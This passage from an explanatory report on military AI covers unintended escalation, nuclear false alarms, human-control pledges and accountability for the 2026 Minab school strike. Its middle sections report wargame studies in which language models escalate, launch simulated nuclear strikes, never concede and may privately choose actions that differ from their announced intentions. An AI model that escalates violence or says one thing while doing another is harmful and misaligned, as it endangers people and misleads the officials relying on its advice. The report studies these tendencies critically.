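Surveys also miss the influence of the reviewer's organisation. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, so an officer who follows a bad recommendation would be obeying the rules. Superiors can add pressure even without such procedures. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that about two weeks into any conflict, forces begin to exhaust their target lists and commanders demand more targets.

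Armed forces could learn more from their own exercises and records than from surveys, by counting how often reviewers overrule the software and how often they are right. In March 2026, Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects the people who use it. A former official suggested that, because of the urgency of deploying the models, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

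## Could faster decisions start or widen a war that neither side chose?

A mistaken attack does not have to lead to war. The United States and Iran did not go on to a wider war after USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In January 2020, hours after Iran had launched a missile attack, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting American retaliation shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard, and again no war followed. Governments had days to work out what had happened before deciding how to respond. The danger of war is greater if one side responds within minutes, before anyone has established the facts.

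A war that neither side chose is one that both governments would have avoided if they had known the facts in time. It could start with a false alarm, two automated systems reacting to each other, or a leader who attacks first for fear of being too late.

### A false alarm that nobody checks

A sensor or a piece of software reports an attack that isn't happening. An officer passes the report on, because waiting for confirmation might leave no time to decide. A leader with only minutes left orders a response, and the supposed attacker, now actually under attack, fires back. Everyone involved may have acted reasonably on the information they had.

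A example with invented numbers shows how much checking a warning against a second, independent sensor can help. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year. Real attacks come at a rate of one every 1,000 years in calm times and one every ten years during a crisis. The second sensor confirms 99 percent of real attacks but also 1 percent of false alarms.

| Chance that the alarm is real | Calm times | Crisis |
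|---|---|---|
| Before anyone checks | 0.1% | 9% |
| The second sensor confirms it | 9% | 91% |
| The second sensor finds nothing | 0.001% | 0.1% |

In a crisis, a leader who doesn't check an alarm against a second sensor acts on a warning that is ten times more likely to be false than real. A check would show which it is in most cases, but people are least willing to wait in a crisis because the alarm is more believable than usual. The check helps less if the two sensors can fail together, for instance because one program processes the data from both.

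### Two automated systems that react to each other

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. One navy's boats switch on their targeting radar when a foreign vessel comes within five miles. The other navy's boats jam any targeting radar they detect. The first navy's software classifies jamming as preparation for an attack and fires at the source, and a boat is sinking before officers ashore understand what happened. Each navy approved its own rules and may have tested them thoroughly, but neither could test them against the other's secret software.

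Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response takes ten seconds and is 50 percent larger than the one before, the twelfth comes after two minutes and is about 130 times as large as the original provocation. If each response is instead 20 percent smaller, the twelfth is only about 7 percent as large as the provocation. An automated defence that only shoots down incoming missiles therefore adds little to the exchange, while one that also fires at the launcher could make it grow.

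No known war has started this way, so writers on military AI often use the stock market as an example. On 6 May 2010, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. According to the US market regulators' joint report that September, high-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

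The Dow Jones index fell that afternoon to about 9 percent below the previous day's close. A safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Nobody had designed the programs to produce a crash together. Researchers disagree about how much of the crash the fund caused, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders had added to the pressure on prices.

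The flash crash ended when the exchange halted trading, but nobody can halt two armies that way. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. In other ways, markets are more dangerous than battlefields, because trading programs can pass the same contract back and forth thousands of times, while a launcher can fire each missile only once and then needs reloading. Boats and aircraft also take time to reach one another. These physical limits give commanders chances to intervene, though they do less to slow jamming and cyberattacks. The flash crash is good evidence that automated rules can interact in ways their owners did not foresee, but it isn't evidence of how often weapons would do so.

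In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the US research organisation RAND described a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia involving the United States, Japan and China, whose forces relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A captain who sees a damaged enemy ship hold its fire may take this as an offer to stop, but software will not unless a programmer anticipated the situation. Because people had to decide how imaginary machines would behave, the game could show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

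### A leader who fears being too late

A leader can also start an unwanted war deliberately, out of mistaken fear. Suppose a government's intelligence staff believe that a rival's new targeting software could help the rival find and destroy most of their country's missiles within an hour. During a crisis, the rival moves its aircraft to scattered airfields as a precaution. The leader can't tell this from preparation for an attack, and expects to lose the missiles while waiting for proof. Each side may attack because it expects the other to, like the householder and burglar in Schelling's example.

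Leaders felt pressure to decide quickly long before computers. In 1914, Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise its army. After Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German generals believed that each day spent on diplomacy weakened their military position, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Historians still disagree about whether German leaders wanted war anyway, so this may not be an example of a war that neither side chose. But it shows how a military timetable can make leaders feel that they can't spare even a few days for diplomacy.

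Requiring a person to approve every shot would interrupt the exchange between the uncrewed boats, but it would not prevent the other two kinds of war, in which a person already gives the order. The people giving those orders need time, accurate information and some confidence that their forces will survive if they wait.

### What happened when language models led the countries

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight fictional nations interact for 14 turns, each representing a day. One model played all eight nations in each simulation. Every turn, each nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times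 in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one that began after an invasion and one that began after a cyberattack. They did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

The researchers gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up each nation's scores every turn. The table shows the neutral scenario. The last two columns are percentages of all actions.

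| Model | Average escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4 Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

None of the models significantly reduced its escalation over the 14 turns in any scenario, and some escalation scores jumped by more than half in a single turn. All the models tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 Base was by far the most likely to use nuclear weapons. However, it lacked the training that makes commercial models follow instructions and avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues did not consider it representative of deployed models.

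The average escalation score can be misleading. In this scenario, Llama 2 sometimes launched nuclear attacks and GPT-4 used no violence, yet Llama 2 scored less than half as much as GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, and threatening gestures and non-violent escalation added to its score. A government would care much more about the rare nuclear attack than about the average.

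These results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced all five. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is also mainly of historical interest. It compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, using a game with two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. Payne, who later ran his own simulations, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. But their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked a model to act out the players' discussion or only list the team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction between players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

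### Deadlines in Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each game, two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union faced a crisis. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

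At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and a King's College London announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives that percentage for threats. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

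In 12 of the games, whichever side was behind at a set deadline would lose. The deadline made a large difference to GPT-5.2.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the highest level it reached in each game (1,000 is all-out nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |
| Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne concludes that a model may seem restrained in one situation and be aggressive in another, so testers should vary the deadlines. But the deadline limited the number of turns. The models still went through every stage of reasoning before each move, so they had no less time to think. The games are therefore closer to the situation of a leader who fears acting too late than to that of an officer who has no time to check an alarm. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of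 the deadline from the effects of other features of the scenarios.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded while its opponent attacked would normally have moved closer to defeat. Real governments may also lose ground by conceding, but they can gain from it if the other side stops attacking.

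Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only make actions more severe and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions in both games, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. The critic adds that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions, a less alarming figure than 95 percent of games.

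There is a case for simulating only accidents that escalate a conflict, since a missile launched by mistake is more dangerous than one that fails to launch. It is then reasonable to study how the models respond to these accidents, but not to count the accidents themselves as the models' choices.

### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral 7B, a small model. They changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and separately added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

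| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to plan how to avoid unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, the model launched no nuclear attacks. Adding a short summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of 8 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users without technical skills can control much of the problem.

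Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed, but they are weaker evidence that such instructions can be relied on. The average escalation score still rose over the 14 days in every version. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model might have scored well by giving in to an aggressor. Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, because they expected it to escalate quickly. But its initial score was lower than those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original study, which suggests that the test was easier than they intended. Different instructions, or a deadline, may also make a model more aggressive, given that 50 words can make it more cautious.

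### Why a simulated choice is weak evidence about a government

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about human leaders. Military wargames exist largely to study how people reason under pressure. Players bring professional experience and habits they may never have written down, and they can explain their decisions afterwards.

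Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might escalate more than people. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts will therefore have been trained on more of the threats than the doubts. This explanation is plausible but untested.

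A government also differs from a single model choosing from a list. Advisers disagree, allies object, generals ask for clarification and leaders fear for their families. Payne thinks such fear may help to explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. He also considers the possibility that human restraint is weaker than it looks and leaders have not faced enough pressure to break it.

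The simulations are more relevant to the advice leaders might receive. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in selecting targets and assessing escalation. If an officer asks a model for options in a crisis, its tendency to treat defeat as unacceptable could influence which options it lists. Shaw and Nave found that people often adopt a chatbot's wrong answer, so leaving the decision to a human does not fully protect against this tendency. Nobody has yet tested whether senior officials would follow an escalatory recommendation in a realistic crisis.

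### How many minutes a nuclear warning leaves

*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) defines strategic stability as the ability of states to go through a crisis without resorting to nuclear weapons. This ability depends partly on how quickly leaders think they must act. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less, and one fired between India and Pakistan may take less than ten.

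Tasks other than deciding use up much of an incoming missile's flight time. Satellites have to detect the launch, officers have to assess it and reach the president, and the order has to reach missile crews soon enough for them to launch before the enemy's missiles land. By common estimates, a US president would have about ten minutes at most to decide how to respond to an attack with land-based missiles. If a submarine fired from nearby, the president might have almost no time.

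The president may also have to decide without much advice. According to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, emergency conferences in exercises and real incidents often started before key advisers had received the notification. Sometimes no adviser joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the officer who explains the nuclear options. Saving three minutes on processing would help only if advisers could join the call in that time.

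A leader has to decide within these minutes only if the country plans to launch on warning. A government that trusts its second-strike capability can wait to find out whether nuclear explosions have occurred and decide hours later.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the US warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. A program that simulated an attack for training had got into the live warning system.

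On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed in ways that did not fit a real attack, and the warning sensors showed no missiles. The cause was a failed 46-cent computer chip, which was inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later recalled an aide waking him one night to report 220 missiles, then 2,200. He was about to call Carter when the aide rang again to say that other systems had not confirmed the attack. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

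The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack because any missiles would still have been below the horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction to his superiors, though he later said he had been only about half sure. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the alarm.

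In 1979 and 1980, independent sensors revealed the errors within minutes. Software that automatically compared the displays with the original sensor data could have found them faster. In 1983, no independent sensor data was available in time, so Petrov had to judge whether the attack made sense. An automatic rule that relayed every warning rated highly reliable would have relayed this one.

It is unclear how close any of these alarms came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. In the American cases, a launch would have required several more decisions after the alarm. But all three alarms ended safely after somebody looked for a reason to disbelieve them, and faster decisions would have left less time to look.

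### Could AI prevent false alarms?

A well-designed AI system might have recognised the 1983 false alarm as sunlight by comparing the satellite's image with weather data and images from other angles. It could also give leaders more time by detecting signs of a real attack earlier, or reassure a nervous leader by showing that the rival's bombers are still on the ground. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that AI improves strategic warning but also creates new vulnerabilities and could increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

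A more reliable warning system could make officers less alert, as people tend to become with consistently accurate machines. Suppose AI cuts false alarms in the earlier example from one a year to one in ten years. Before any check, a crisis alarm would then have a 50 percent chance of being real, up from 9 percent. The drop in false alarms would be a large benefit, but officers would have better reason to believe each alarm, and could lose part of that benefit if they became less alert.

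Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a model on. They have to use simulations and missile tests, and an actual attack might look like neither. A hacker who understood the model might try to create a false warning or hide a real one.

The LessWrong critic suggests that future nuclear treaties could include AI systems that can flag a doubtful escalation or veto it, but never start one. A system that could only flag doubts would add little danger if it worked within seconds. A veto is riskier, because an enemy that could trigger it might attack without fear of retaliation.

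### Finding missile launchers and submarines

AI could shorten the time leaders have to make a nuclear decision even if it has no role in nuclear command. Many states protect their missiles by hiding them on lorries or submarines. Software that searches satellite images, radar and underwater recordings could find them faster, perhaps before they have time to move. Fast conventional missiles might then destroy some of the hidden ones. A government that once expected to survive an attack and respond later may decide it has to launch on warning.

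This fear could grow quickly as tracking improves. Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

If the chance rises from 50 to 90 percent, the attacker is still almost certain to face retaliation. If it rises further to 99 percent, the defender will probably have nothing left. In reality, the chances are not independent, because one good decoy design could protect many launchers and one broken code could reveal all of them.

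Rendall and colleagues describe the concern that very advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop the few weapons that survive a first strike. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superhuman AI would struggle to overcome them. Even if he is right, fear of these capabilities could still lead a government to act hastily.

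Only some countermeasures make a crisis safer. Decoys and quieter submarines let a government wait before deciding whether to fire. Sending launchers out of their bases may protect them, but can look like preparation to fire. Giving local commanders permission to launch protects against the loss of the leadership, but reduces control over each weapon. A state might also build more missiles. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, partly with tactical weapons intended for regional wars.

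Fast conventional targeting could also widen an existing war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and an observer can't easily tell which one a launcher holds. If US forces used AI to find and strike launchers that threatened American ships, they might destroy nuclear weapons by accident. Chinese leaders could then conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. If the strikes came more slowly, each side would have more time to notice the problem and explain its intentions.

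### What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2022, repeated in May 2026) |
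| United Kingdom and France | With the United States, they will keep human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions (August 2022) |
| China | With the United States, it affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in nuclear matters (2026) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
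| Pakistan | It supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle |

The joint statement by Biden and Xi matters because the two governments agree on little else about military AI. The promises all rule out letting a computer launch nuclear weapons on its own, and so reduce the danger of an automated nuclear exchange.

Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France also covers actions "critical to informing" that decision, which could include assessing a warning. None of the governments said how much a person must understand about an automated assessment or how long they should have to consider it. The promises also don't cover conventional systems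 that track another country's launchers, although these could pressure that country's leaders to launch early.

The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear powers have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and as of July were not discussing how to enforce the principle. SIPRI finds a lack of shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". Russia has opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power, especially a weaker one, would keep a promise of human control.

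Even perfect compliance with a basic requirement for human control would not solve the problem of false alarms. If Petrov had passed on the false warning in September 1983 and Soviet leaders had launched their missiles in response, the launch would have met that requirement, because people would have assessed the alarm and made the decision.

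## Who answers for a strike when the review was brief?

A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself", as Lyngaas reported. That does not settle which people should answer for a mistake when software proposes a target and a person approves it, or whether someone who had three minutes to check the target had a fair chance to refuse it.

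### Four kinds of accountability

A mistaken strike can lead to four kinds of accountability, which require different proof.

| | What somebody has to show | Effect of a short review | Effect of a recommendation nobody can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's forces made the attack, and it broke international law | May show that the state failed to take feasible precautions | Small, because a state answers for the tools its forces use |
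| Criminal liability | A particular person did the act with the state of mind that the crime requires | Supports a claim of honest mistake, unless the person knowingly skipped a check | Makes it harder to prove what the person knew |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and a superior who controlled them knew or should have known and did not act | A pattern of rushed reviews may have warned the superior | The superior can say that nothing in the output gave a warning |
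| Duty to investigate and explain | There is credible information about possible unlawful harm | Leaves fewer notes to examine | Makes the software's own records essential |

A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. Nobody has to prove that an individual meant to break the law, unless the rule requires intent. Under the principle of precaution, the main issue is whether the attackers took every feasible step to verify the target. Lack of time is a weaker excuse if they set the pace themselves. Enforcement is weak because international courts usually need both states' consent to hear a case. Iran sued the United States over the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

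Prosecutors must prove an individual's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, but neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, where the attacker knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Ordinary carelessness is not a war crime, though US military law can punish it as dereliction of duty. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military took administrative action against 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime. The general in charge said it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

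The criminal doctrine of command responsibility applies only if subordinates committed a crime. It is narrower than what soldiers commonly say, which is that a commander is responsible for everything a unit does. If the staff made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented or punished. A commander who personally approved the strike would have to answer for that decision directly.

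The duty to investigate needs the least proof, because it exists to find out what happened. International law requires states to investigate possible war crimes by their own forces, but gives much less guidance on how much they must publish.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon said only that its investigation was continuing.

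The US government has not confirmed a death toll, and other figures differ. Within days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the strike had killed 150 students, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths, and Lyngaas cites Iranian state media as saying at least 168 children were killed. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

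In early April the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final death toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The count still comes from one government, but outsiders could check it more easily than a round number, and it is lower than earlier Iranian claims. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the deaths, and asked what boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls, so if it is accurate, the school taught both.

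The suspected cause is an old error in the target data. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence still classified the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

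Officials also blamed the schedule. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the targets. Using Maven, staff did much of the work of preparing target lists in several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

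The United States had a military reason to strike many targets at once, because it wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But Iran did not force it to hurry with the school, which had stood there for years. Planners could have left a building with unverified data off the first day's list without postponing the campaign.

Just Security, a website on law and national security, mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. Bloomberg described a warning that stayed in the wrong computer system, though the two accounts could both be true of different warnings. The difference matters legally because if a warning never reached the planners, the failure is mainly the organisation's, but if a commander read and ignored one, that could support a case against the commander.

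### What part did AI play?

No official body has published a finding that AI caused the strike. Bloomberg's sources say over-reliance on AI contributed to it. They say some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Three senators have cited reports that an AI platform relied on outdated geographical data, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes this.

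In Bloomberg's account, the school was already wrongly labelled as a base when it entered Maven, so the software did not introduce the error. The site was then among the recommended targets for the first day. Analysts compiling a list by hand from the same database would have started with the same error. They might have used some of the hours that work takes to look at a recent image, or they might have copied the label.

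Maven may therefore have contributed through automation bias, if staff wrongly believed it had checked the data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often form a different idea of what a tool does. If so, the staff may have left the check for old intelligence to the software when Palantir thought they were doing it themselves.

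Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped find the error if the military had asked for such a check earlier, but it doesn't show that the version in use in February malfunctioned.

### Applying the law to Minab

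Officials say that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the attack was American, so it should be easy to show that it was. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence", and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

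The phrase "beyond negligence" matters because a merely careless mistake would not normally be a war crime. But reasonable grounds are a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the mission cannot convict anyone. A court would also need to establish what particular people knew.

Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. If a reviewer saw the label "Revolutionary Guard facility", had a few minutes and received no warning, relying on the label may have been reasonable. It would be harder to defend if the screen also showed that the latest image was eight years old. Corn added that a commander or the commander's advisers have to know where their information comes from, so a senior officer could be at fault even if the reviewer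 was not.

Officials cited by Bloomberg described small decisions that added up, rather than a single catastrophic one. This helps explain how a strike might break the law without anyone being guilty of a crime. One person failed to correct a database, another set a deadline, a third cut a team and a fourth trusted what a screen showed. Each person's actions may fall short of the standard for criminal liability, but the state would still be responsible for what they did together.

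### An investigation without a published report

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation in March, and a general from outside the command is leading it. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), on the Russian news site 72news.ru, cited The Atlantic and reported that the cause had still not been disclosed and that the toll was more than 170.

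The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By July it had failed for months to launch the final phase, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of the same CNN reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

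The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon could delay disclosure by keeping the investigation open, because the 30 days start only when the investigation ends. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the report's release.

Even a published report may not identify who was at fault. The Army recently investigated an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that investigators set out to establish the facts, that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach, and that they recommended no disciplinary action. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks but punished nobody. The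 United States has so far given families in Minab neither an admission nor an explanation.

To establish who could have prevented the Minab strike, and how, an investigator would need records from every stage.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The site's database entry, with the date and author of every change | When the label became wrong, and who was supposed to correct it |
| The analyst's 2019 remarks, and a log of who opened them | Whether the warning reached anyone who planned the strike |
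| Maven's logs, including its inputs, software version, rankings and alerts | Whether the software recommended the site, and on what basis |
| What each reviewer's screen displayed | Whether the age of the images was visible |
| The times at which each person opened and approved the file | How long each review lasted |
| Orders about deadlines and the number of targets | Who set the pace |
| The legal advice, no-strike list and estimate of civilian harm | Which checks took place, and what they assumed |
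| Other targets that reviewers rejected or postponed | Whether refusing a target was realistic |
| Training materials and the contract with Palantir | Why staff expected the software to find old data |

Some of these records are easy to lose. Palantir has changed Maven since the strike, so investigators would need the old version to reproduce what the staff saw in February. Given the same data, the current version might show a warning that nobody saw then. The recorded approval times may also be longer than the actual reviews, since a file may stay open for twenty minutes while its reviewer deals with something else.

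### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon had a programme for preventing civilian harm and learning from it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, evaluated the programme's progress, not any particular strike, in a report dated 13 May.

The department had adopted a plan in August 2022 with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 it had mostly met seven objectives and partly met four. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed drastic cuts. As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision on them, but parts of the department had acted as if he had approved them. They stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many specialist staff left or moved to other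 jobs.

Bloomberg's sources say that Hegseth's cuts reduced several civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. The Army also stopped paying instructors who trained red teams, the people whose job is to challenge a plan and look for misidentified targets. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant may help the remaining staff, but only with strikes that someone asks them to review.

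The inspector general blames the cuts for only some of the programme's problems. Hiring had been slow, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, so the programme was already behind schedule when Hegseth's officials began to dismantle it. An official also said the tool for tracking progress contained incomplete and inaccurate data.

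The report concludes that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security says the Pentagon is violating the law. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader the same, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way, but did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former Pentagon official who had led assessments of civilian harm called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

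The cuts also affect the duty to investigate. According to The Intercept, the commander overseeing the war said in the week of the report's release that the United States could not corroborate accounts of strikes on hospitals and schools. The unfunded database could have helped to corroborate them. It might not have prevented the Minab strike, because its main purpose was to record harm after it occurred.

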